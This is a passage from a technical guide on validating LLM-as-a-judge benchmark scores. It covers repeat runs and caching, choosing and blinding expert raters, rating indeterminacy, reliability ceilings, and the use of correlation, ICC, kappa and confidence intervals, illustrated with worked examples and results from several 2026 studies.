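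*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) separated variation in the judges' grading from variation in the candidates' answers. Three candidates, GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each answered 120 questions about office documents three times. Three judges then graded every set of answers three times, deciding by majority vote whether the answers contained the claims in the reference answers, 5,414 in all. A candidate's score had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points when the judges regraded the same answers, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 points when the candidate answered again.

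For a benchmark like this one, paying for new answers would improve the ranking more than regrading old ones. But the judges' task was easy, because they only had to check for specific claims and the others could outvote a judge that made a mistake. Scores from 0 to 10 given by a single judge would probably vary more between runs.

Dalerci and colleagues had their judge score 200 cases per task ten times. Repeat scores for the same case had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point out of 10. This was a quarter to a half of the standard deviation between different judges. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but neighbouring models in the ranking often differed by no more than that. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is an older model, so the study is better evidence about how noise averages out than about current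 judges.

The results from *MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sports and health coaching, look much worse. *MoveBench* reports three runs for each of three judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between runs was 0.05 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.11 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and then to 0.76.

Li and colleagues warn that three runs are too few to predict how much future scores will vary. All three judges' scores fell from the first run to the second and again from the second to the third, a pattern that random noise would produce only once in 216 tries. Either the runs are listed from highest to lowest, or something besides random noise changed between them.

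### How many repeats to run

Suppose a judge scores the same answer repeatedly and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Averaging k scores divides the standard deviation by √k, so halving it takes four times as many scores. The average of three runs would have a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and the average of ten would have one of 0.19.

Noise of this size matters a lot for single answers. Two equally good answers might each get a 7 in three of five runs, a 6 in one and an 8 in one, which again gives a standard deviation of about 0.6. If the judge scores each answer once, the two scores will differ 56% of the time. Anyone who uses the scores to pick out individual answers, such as the best or worst, should average several runs.

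For a candidate's average over 200 answers, one run already reduces the judge's noise to about 0.04 points. Three runs would reduce it to 0.02 but hardly improve the overall precision. If the quality of B's answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5, the choice of questions alone adds an uncertainty of 1.5/√200, or 0.106 points. Together with the judge's noise, this makes 0.114 points with one run and 0.109 with three, a very small improvement for 2,000 extra judgments. In Anand's formula for the error of a judged benchmark, repeat runs also shrink only the judge's own noise, not the effects of the questions or the choice of judge.

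Ayyagari's results show the effect of this averaging. Across ten runs, no judge changed its overall verdict on whether a candidate beat the baseline model. Six of the nine gaps between neighbouring candidates in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too small to be reliable. All six would have been too small even with a perfectly consistent judge, because 500 questions were not enough to separate the candidates.

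Run-to-run noise can still change the order of candidates with very close scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent of the four judges, changed its top five in at least 36% of pairs of runs because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place. In the invented benchmark, A's lead of 0.2 points over B is safe because the noise in the gap is about 0.06 points. If two candidates were truly 0.05 points apart, a single run would put them in the wrong order about one time in five. Averaging three runs would reduce this to about one time in thirteen.

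Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, and Yagubyan at least ten for pairwise comparisons. For the invented benchmark, five runs on the 100 test answers and one run on everything else should be enough, with extra runs for any candidates less than about 0.1 points apart. The makers should set this rule before they see the ranking and average all the runs, including the original one. Otherwise they could keep rerunning the judge until their preferred candidate came first. They should also compare the judge with the experts using the same number of runs per answer as the ranking, because averaging more runs would test a less noisy judge than the one that produced the ranking.

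All these calculations assume that the errors on different answers are independent. The makers can test this by comparing the average score of the 100 test answers across runs. If the errors are independent, these averages should have a standard deviation of 0.6/√100, or 0.06 points. If they vary much more than that, as the *MoveBench* scores appear to, something is affecting many answers at once, and more questions won't average it away.

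### Repeats that are only copies

A judge can also appear consistent because repeat requests return saved replies instead of running it again. Anand planned three runs for every answer, but 99.8% of the repeats were initially exact copies of earlier replies. The gateway, which passed requests to the models, had stored each reply and returned it whenever the same request arrived, so the judge's noise appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem because the log included the identifier attached to each reply.

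The makers should turn off this kind of caching and check that every repeat has a new identifier. If they can't turn it off, Ayyagari suggests adding a different short, meaningless string to each prompt so that no two requests are identical. Ayyagari didn't do this, and notes that if the platform returned some stored replies, the true flip rates are higher than reported.

Readers can rarely check for such problems in published work. In Anand's audit, only about a fifth of the 227 papers with judged comparisons report whether the evaluation was repeated.

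### Consistent scores that are wrong

A judge can give the same wrong score each time, even when the repeats are real. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times each. Llama gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Nine people also scored every answer. The correlation with the average human score was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average, and Qwen's nearly 10.

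Disagreement among the people can't explain this, because their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. The answers came from a small version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, so a frontier judge scoring modern answers might do much better. But more runs would not have helped these two judges, because their scores hardly varied from run to run.

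## Building the expert-scored sample

To find out whether the judge's scores are right as well as consistent, the makers of the invented benchmark pay experts to score 40 answers. They have to choose the answers and the experts carefully, because either choice can make the same judge look better or worse.

### Choosing the 40 answers

The makers draw 20 questions at random, keeping the benchmark's mix of questions with and without reference answers, and use two candidates' answers to each. Five candidates form ten pairs, and each pair appears on two questions, so every candidate contributes eight answers.

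*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the answers for human scoring at random. If the makers picked them by hand, they might favour clear cases, on which judges and experts agree easily. Taking eight answers from each candidate lets the makers notice if the judge scores one candidate very differently than the experts do, but eight won't reveal a small difference.

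Using two answers to the same question tests whether the judge can tell the better one from the worse, as the ranking requires. With only one answer per question, the judge's scores might correlate with the experts' just because both give low scores on hard questions and high scores on easy ones.

A random sample may contain few bad answers. If 5% of the benchmark's answers deserve less than 4 points, a sample of 40 will contain two of them on average and has about a 13% chance of containing none. Compensating by taking more answers from the top and bottom of the judge's scores inflates the judge's correlation with the experts.

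Suppose the judge's scores follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship with the experts' scores, with a correlation of 0.60 across all 1,000 answers. If half the sample came from the judge's top quarter and half from its bottom quarter, the correlation would be about 0.71. It would rise because the sample leaves out the middling answers, which are the hardest to put in order, even though the judge is no better. A correlation of zero would stay at zero. *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources* defends this kind of sampling as a way to detect weak relationships, but acknowledges the inflation.

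*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of 300 of its 2,500 samples, chosen to widen the range of scores. It warns that the agreement figures apply only to those 300.

The makers can still study bad answers by adding some with low judge scores and reporting the results on them separately. They can also oversample any group of answers if they record each answer's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. In the invented benchmark, those might be the questions without reference answers.

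A narrow range of quality in the sample lowers the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people rated the analogies in 90 model outputs. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the judge's was 0.66 overall but 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose outputs varied less.

### Choosing the people

The same judge can look good or useless depending on which people score the answers it is compared on. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan had Qwen 2.5 32B rate the same summaries and compared its scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

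| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge would have seemed fairly good if compared only with the experts' ratings, but worthless if compared only with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker agreed well with the other four, so they were not rating at random, but the experts predicted their ratings as poorly as the judge did. From the smallest Qwen 2.5 judge to the 32B one, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

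The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. The system that wrote the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the news article, which explained 11% to 16% of their variance, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Ratings that depend so little on the system can't validate a ranking of systems, even if they are consistent.

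Narayanan doesn't conclude that crowdworkers are bad raters. SummEval had screened them, and they rated once, alone, while the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second. The cause of the split between the panels is unknown, and the split comes from a single dataset. Few other datasets would allow the same test. Of the 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval had separate ratings from two groups that could be compared on individual answers.

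The makers of the invented benchmark should choose experts who could answer the questions themselves and have no stake in any candidate, and should report who they were. After scoring, the makers can check whether the experts tend to prefer the same answer in each of the 20 pairs. If the experts agree only about which questions produced good answers, their scores provide little evidence of which candidate is better.

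### Keeping the scores independent

The experts shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description of it, which was often of a stronger or weaker model. Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, although the description had no effect on the quality of the work people produced with the model. The participants gave their impressions of a model rather than scoring single answers with a rubric, so the effect on experts may be smaller. Still, hiding the models' names takes almost no effort. The makers also need to edit both the judge's and the experts' copies to remove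 any line in which a candidate names itself.

Experts shouldn't see the judge's scores either. An expert who sees that the judge gave an 8 may look for reasons to give an 8, so their agreement would partly measure the judge's influence. Seeing other experts' scores can have a similar effect. As Narayanan notes, Krippendorff's alpha among SummEval's experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see each other's scores. Some of the changes may have corrected mistakes, but agreement after such a round doesn't show how closely experts agree when they score independently.

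The experts use the same rubric as the judge and see the same question, answer and reference answer, because otherwise a disagreement could come from different instructions. Each expert should get the answers in a different random order, with the two answers to a question far apart, because the judge sees only one answer at a time.

At least two experts score every answer. With only one, the makers of the sample couldn't tell whether the judge had made a mistake or the expert had an unusual opinion. The makers also keep each expert's original scores, since an average of 7 could come from two 7s or from a 4 and a 10. If the experts discuss their disagreements, any agreed score goes in a separate column. Dropping ratings that disagree makes the raters look more reliable than they were, as happened in two datasets that Narayanan examined, which contain only the three most similar ratings out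 of as many as five.

### Answers that could deserve more than one score

Two careful experts can score the same answer differently without either being wrong. Suppose a question asks how a small firm should choose a supplier, and an answer covers price, quality and delivery well but leaves out contract terms. Under the benchmark's rubric, an answer that lacks a substantial part scores 5. One expert considers contract terms a substantial part and gives a 5, while the other considers them a detail and gives an 8. Each might accept that the other's score is reasonable.

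*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls it rating indeterminacy when the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. Most studies make raters choose only one rating. Suppose 30% of raters think that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment, and half of them choose each label. Their choices look exactly like those of raters who think only one label is reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from the choices alone which ratings people found reasonable, unless the instructions cover every such case.

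This can lead to the wrong choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But when the comparison allowed for every rating people would have accepted, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions matched those of people 30% less well.

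However, the datasets recorded only the one rating each person chose, so the researchers had to simulate which other ratings people would have accepted. The best measure using single choices also did almost as well, as long as fewer than about 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative label would have accepted the positive one too.

They mainly advise writing instructions for cases where two ratings seem reasonable. For the supplier question, the rubric could state whether an answer must cover contract terms. The makers should settle such points using spare answers before they finalize the judge's prompt, because the judge needs the same rule. Where no rule is possible, they advise letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 10, an expert could give a score along with the lowest and highest scores they would accept. A judge's score of 7 is probably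 not a mistake if both experts would accept anything from 6 to 8.

### How closely the experts agree

A correlation of 0.65 between the judge and the experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. A leave-one-rater-out comparison correlates each expert's scores with the average of the other experts' scores. The results show how closely a typical expert agrees with the others, which gives a baseline for the judge. With only two experts, this is the correlation between their scores.

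Even a perfect judge can't reach a correlation of 1 with the experts' scores, because those scores contain noise. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that the reliability of a panel's average, R, is the correlation we would expect between its averages and those of a similar panel scoring the same answers. Suppose the answers' average scores would have a variance of 1.6 if infinitely many such experts scored them, and the noise in the actual panel's averages adds 0.9. The total variance is 2.5, so R is 1.6/2.5, or 0.64.

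Now imagine a perfect judge that always gives the endless panel's average. The noise in the actual panel's scores is unrelated to this judge's scores, so the covariance between the two sets of scores is just 1.6. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives

highest correlation = 1.6/√(1.6 × 2.5) = √(1.6/2.5) = √R = 0.80

More experts raise this ceiling. If two single experts have a correlation of r, the average of k experts has a reliability of

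R = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. For r = 0.47, it gives these results:

| Experts | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the same ceiling in a form that allows both the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement to vary between items. This form needs the individual ratings, which is another reason to keep them. Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Forty answers and two experts fall short of this, so the makers will get only a rough estimate of their ceiling. A third expert would be a good use of any spare money.

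The ceiling helps show whether a low correlation comes from a weak model or from noisy ratings. Cumlin tested a program that predicts how people rate the sound quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with people's average ratings was 0.87 on all 2,500 recordings, where the ceiling was 0.95. On clean recordings, the correlation fell to 0.62 and the ceiling fell to 0.82. Noisier ratings therefore explain part of the drop, and the program may be responsible for the rest.

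A model can be a poor predictor of human ratings even when noise in those ratings lowers the correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 between a model's predictions and people's ratings of how safe streets looked. Single ratings were noisy, with a reliability of only 0.14, but a model could still have reached a correlation of up to 0.74 with the average ratings. Dividing by that maximum to correct for noise raises the model's correlation to only 0.36, so it would have done poorly even against noiseless ratings.

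Noise in the judge's own scores further lowers the highest correlation it can reach with the experts. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses the square root of the product of the two reliabilities as the limit. With a reliability of 0.64 for the experts and the 0.88 calculated earlier for a judge's single scores, the limit is √(0.64 × 0.88), or 0.75.

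None of these calculations would have revealed the problem with SummEval's crowdworkers, because their average ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, which gives a ceiling of 0.91.

### Comparing a judge with individual experts

In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score how well clinicians communicated with patients played by actors. Four professional patient actors had scored recordings of the same conversations without seeing each other's ratings, and the actors who took part in the conversations had scored them too. GPT-5.4 received the same rubric and instructions, but only a transcript.

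The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human score. In the leave-one-rater-out comparison, the five human sources (the study counted all the actors who took part as one) ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, and the judge would have placed third of six. This result is useful but probably overstates the judge's agreement slightly, because Hasan and colleagues had picked this judge from ten combinations of model and reasoning effort, partly for its agreement with the same human scores. The judge was also compared with an average of five sources, while each human source was compared with an average of only four. Agreement was much weaker on one of the three skills, being explicit, where the correlation was 0.43.

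Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practising managers to rate a model's advice on ten business decisions. Each manager gave four ratings per decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a correlation of 0.73 with the managers' average ratings (0.72 as a rank correlation). The average rank correlation between pairs of managers was only 0.16.

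These last two figures aren't comparable, because averaging 16 managers' ratings removes most of their individual noise. If one manager's ratings have a reliability of 0.16, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of 15. A single manager's correlation with the average of the other 15 should then be around √(0.16 × 0.74), or 0.34. The judge still did much better than that, so it seems to have agreed with the managers' shared view more closely than a typical manager did.

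A judge can score closer to the experts' average than an individual expert does without being a better expert. An expert's scores may differ from the average because of carelessness or personal taste, but also because the expert knows something the others don't. Suppose only one of four experts notices a legal error in an answer and gives it a 3, while the others give it an 8. The average is 6.75. A judge that also misses the error and gives an 8 is 1.25 points from the average, while the expert who noticed it is 3.75 points away.

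Two raters' scores can also correlate highly even when one rater is harsher than the other. The managers' ratings averaged 4.58 and the judge's 3.53, and only 57.5% of the judge's ratings were within a point of the managers' average. The managers gave nearly everything high marks, which may be one reason their ratings correlated so weakly with each other.

Another way to compare a judge with people is to estimate how many of them it could replace. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5's coherence ratings matched the group's average better than those of 29 of the 36 individual people did. But the average of two randomly chosen people matched the group's average about as well as GPT-5 did. Adding more people improved the match substantially, while averaging more runs of GPT-5 helped only a little, probably because most of its remaining errors were the same in every run.

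## Computing and reading the correlation with experts

Once the experts have scored their 40 answers, the makers of the invented benchmark can compare those scores with the judge's. The usual summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Pearson's r is easy to compute, but it leaves out several things the makers need to know.

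### Pearson's r on five answers

With x for the experts' average score on an answer and y for the judge's score, the formula is

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y)/√(Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²)

The top of the fraction is large when the answers that the experts score above their average also get above-average scores from the judge. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. Here are five invented answers:

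| Answer | Experts | Judge | Experts' deviation from mean | Judge's deviation from mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The products add up to 11. The squared deviations add up to 20 for the experts and 10 for the judge, so r is 11/√(20 × 10), or 0.78.

The judge's mean is 8 and the experts' is 6, but r doesn't reflect this gap. If the makers subtract 2 from every judge score, the judge's mean falls by 2 as well, so the deviations stay the same and r is still 0.78. Halving every judge score wouldn't change r either.

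A constant error doesn't change the ranking, but it matters if someone treats the scores as grades, for example by rejecting any model that averages below 7.

### Measures that show what r misses

The table gives five measures for the same five answers, before and after subtracting 2 from the judge's scores.

| Measure | Judge's scores | Judge's scores minus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.78 | 0.78 |
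| Spearman's correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks instead of scores, and is worth adding whenever a few extreme answers could dominate r. Suppose the experts score five answers 8, 8, 9, 9 and 1, and the judge scores them 8, 9, 8, 9 and 1. Pearson's r is 0.98, but it falls to 0 without the last answer, so the scores show only that the judge can recognise one terrible answer. Spearman's correlation for all five is 0.56, which still overstates the agreement, but by less. A plot of the scores would reveal the problem immediately.

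The mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', ignoring which is higher. It is the easiest measure to interpret because it is in points. The makers should report it whenever readers will treat the scores as grades, along with the average signed difference, which shows whether the judge is harsh or lenient. They can also calculate the same error between the two experts, since a judge that is on average 1.2 points from the experts looks quite good if the experts are 1.5 points from each other.

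The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement is useful when the judge's scores will stand in for experts' scores or be mixed with them. Unlike r, it counts a constant gap as disagreement:

ICC = variance between answers/(variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

In the example, these variances are 2.75, 1.8 and 1, so the ICC is 2.75/5.55, or 0.50. Subtracting 2 removes the variance between raters and raises the ICC to 0.73. The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the variance between raters, so it would be 0.73 with or without the subtraction. Papers often report an ICC without naming the version.

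Cohen's kappa is for labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". The chance agreement in its formula depends on how often each rater uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

In *BLUEX v2*, a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a judge and two people decide whether answers met 200 marking criteria. The judge agreed with the first person on 89.5% of the criteria, but kappa was only 0.69. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 66%, so one of the two labels was much more common than the other. The two people agreed with each other on 94.5% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. The judge therefore disagreed with the first person about twice as often as the second person did (10.5% against 5.5%), which is hard to see from the judge's agreement rate alone.

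Ordinary kappa ignores the size of a disagreement. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, usually by squaring them:

weighted κ = 1 − observed squared difference/expected squared difference

The observed value is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same answer, which is 5.6 in the example. The expected value is the same average taken over every pairing of an expert score with a judge score, which is 10. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 5.6/10, or 0.44. It suits grades with a few ordered levels. On a scale from 0 to 10, it gives much the same information as the absolute-agreement ICC, so the makers need only one of the two.

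### How precise 40 answers are

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the value that the makers would get if experts scored all 1,000 answers. Fisher's transformation gives a confidence interval. It is necessary because r can't exceed 1, so a high r has more room to be too high than too low an estimate of the true value. The first step converts r to a number without that limit:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

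With n answers, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). The last step converts both ends back to correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

For r = 0.80 and 40 answers, z is 1.099 and the standard error is 1/√37, or 0.164. The interval for z runs from 0.776 to 1.421, which converts back to 0.65 and 0.89. The same correlation is less precise with fewer answers:

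| Answers | 95% interval for r = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Suppose the judge in the invented benchmark has a correlation of 0.65 with the experts, with an interval of 0.42 to 0.80. The judge may be doing as well as the noise in the scores allows (the estimated limit was 0.75), or it may be mediocre. Two judges with correlations of 0.65 and 0.72 on these 40 answers would be nearly impossible to tell apart.

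Fisher's interval assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, and it can be too narrow when they don't. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a correlation of 0.59 between human and judge ratings of 25 models on one trait. Fisher's formula would give an interval of 0.25 to 0.80. The paper instead reports a bootstrap interval of 0.06 to 0.86, found by recalculating the correlation on thousands of random resamples of the models.

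### Two answers to the same question

The formula also assumes that the 40 answers are independent, but they come from only 20 questions. If a question is unusually hard to judge, the judge may misjudge both answers in the same way, so the second answer adds less information than an answer to a new question would. A rough correction from survey statistics replaces n with

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

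Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how similar two answers to the same question are in their contributions to r. With m = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the 40 answers count as about 27 independent answers, and the interval for r = 0.65 widens from 0.42–0.80 to 0.36–0.83. In the worst case, the second answer to each question adds no information, and the interval is 0.29–0.85, the same as for 20 answers.

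The makers don't have to guess ρ if they use the bootstrap. They draw 20 questions at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keep both answers to each question together, and calculate r. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the r values is the interval. The 200 verdicts in *BLUEX v2* would also need to be resampled by subquestion, because they came from five models' answers to only 11 exam subquestions.

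Differences between questions can also raise r even when the judge can't tell which answer to a question is better. Suppose the experts give two answers to a hard question 3 and 5, and two answers to an easy question 7 and 9. The judge gives the first pair 5 and 3 and the second pair 9 and 7. It gives the worse answer the higher score both times, yet r is 0.60 because both the judge and the experts give higher scores on the easy question.

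The makers can check for this by counting how often the judge and the experts prefer the same answer in the 20 pairs. This count measures what a ranking requires more directly than r does, but 20 pairs give only a rough estimate. Agreement on 15 of them would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 51% to 91%.

### Why r falls when the answers are similar

The same judge gets a lower r on answers of similar quality, even if its errors are no larger. Suppose its scores equal the experts' scores plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of s, then

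r = s/√(s² + 1.5²)

The correlation r is 0.80 with s = 2, 0.55 with s = 1 and 0.32 with s = 0.5, while the mean absolute error stays at about 1.2 points. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

Experts' scores often fall in a narrow range when the candidates are strong, because most of the answers are good. A low r may then mean that the judge is poor or only that the answers are hard to separate, so the benchmark's makers should report the standard deviation of the experts' scores next to r. Even with this range restriction, errors of 1.5 points on answers that differ by 0.5 are a real weakness if the benchmark is meant to rank candidates of similar quality. Averaging over 200 questions partly compensates for it.

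### Single answers and model averages

A judge can agree poorly with people about single answers and still agree well about which models are better. In the psychometric study, people and a panel of up to three judges rated 300 answers from 25 models on five traits, including guardedness (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests) and deference (following the user's framing without offering a judgment). On single answers, the correlation between the human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When the ratings were averaged for each model, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. The table also gives the ICC for single answers, which the study reports for every trait.

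| Trait | ICC, single answers | r, averages of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Averaging reduces the noise in both sets of ratings. Suppose the models' true averages have a variance of 0.5, and the human and judge ratings of each answer each add independent noise with a variance of 2. The correlation for single answers is then 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 0.20. In the study, people rated between 7 and 19 answers from each model, with an average of 12. Averaging 12 answers per model would cut the noise variance to 2/12 and raise the correlation to 0.5/(0.5 + 2/12), or 0.75, even though neither the people nor the judge would be any better at rating individual answers.

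A paper that reports only the correlation between model averages therefore gives little evidence about whether a single score is reliable. But a ranking of models depends on the averages, so a low correlation on single answers isn't necessarily a reason to reject a judge used for ranking.

A judge and human raters can also agree on averages while responding to different things. For verbosity, which the study defined as unrequested elaboration, the judges' average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the models' average word counts, and the human ratings at 0.44. The judges seem to have rated mostly length, which people considered only one part of verbosity.

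The other difficulty is that there are far fewer models than answers. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, tested 11 models on questions from Japan's national assessment for middle schools. Two of the researchers marked the open-ended answers, and so did GPT-4o. The correlation between the marks the models received from the researchers and from GPT-4o was 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese.

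With 11 models, Fisher's interval is 0.65 to 0.97 for science and 0.00 to 0.88 for mathematics, so the mathematics result hardly rules out a judge that can't rank the models at all. The Japanese result isn't evidence for or against the judge, because there were only four questions and the human markers gave eight of the 11 models exactly 25%, which left almost no variation to correlate.

The science result also shows that a judge can have a high r even when its marks differ from people's. GPT-4o gave nine of the 11 models lower marks than the people did, and its marks were 10 percentage points lower on average. It ranked the models well, but its marks would have been poor estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly.

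The invented benchmark has only five candidates. Even if the judge's average scores for them had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' averages, the confidence interval would run from 0.09 to 0.99. The correlation would also depend heavily on the gap between E and the leaders, which is already easy to see, and would be almost no help in determining whether B is better than A. The benchmark's makers should list the five pairs of averages instead.

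### What studies find in medicine

Published correlations vary too much for any single figure to serve as a pass mark. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks. Thirteen studies in their comparison reported correlations with experts (ten using Pearson's r and three using Spearman's), which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Correlations were lowest for counselling and for clinical texts judged on many criteria, and higher for tasks with clearer requirements, such as scoring clinical skills.

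A correlation of 0.65 in the invented benchmark would therefore be fairly typical. But the studies used different tasks, experts and ranges of quality, all of which affect r, and researchers may be more likely to report high correlations. The median summarizes published results better than it predicts a new judge's correlation.

Li and colleagues also found that a judge could look better or worse depending on the measure used. In one study, the judge agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59. In another, the judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one of several experts is an easy standard to meet, and it gets easier the more the experts disagree.

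### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on pairwise comparisons. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, including the frontier models of spring 2026.

Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, although the study attributes the gap to it. If A, B and a tie were equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be one third, and a judge with 85% agreement would have a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement figures left out the pairs that people had called ties, but kappa apparently included them, and judges often disagree with people about ties. Reporting kappa next to raw agreement is still good advice, but both figures should cover the same answers.

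A judge's results on one benchmark also don't carry over reliably to another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where people had chosen the answer they preferred, but ranked 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Kappa rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.61 with GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, but only from 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench. This is probably because people disagree with each other about MT-Bench answers, which limits how well any judge can match them. A new benchmark therefore needs its own expert sample, even if the judge did well on other benchmarks.

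### Undergraduate essays and marks near the middle

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model judges with university markers. In the Cambridge-led study, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and the rest to test it. The table gives the range across the three models. British universities group marks into degree classes, such as a First for 70 and above and an upper second for 60 to 69.

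| University | Spearman's correlation | Same degree class | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.58–0.67 | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 |
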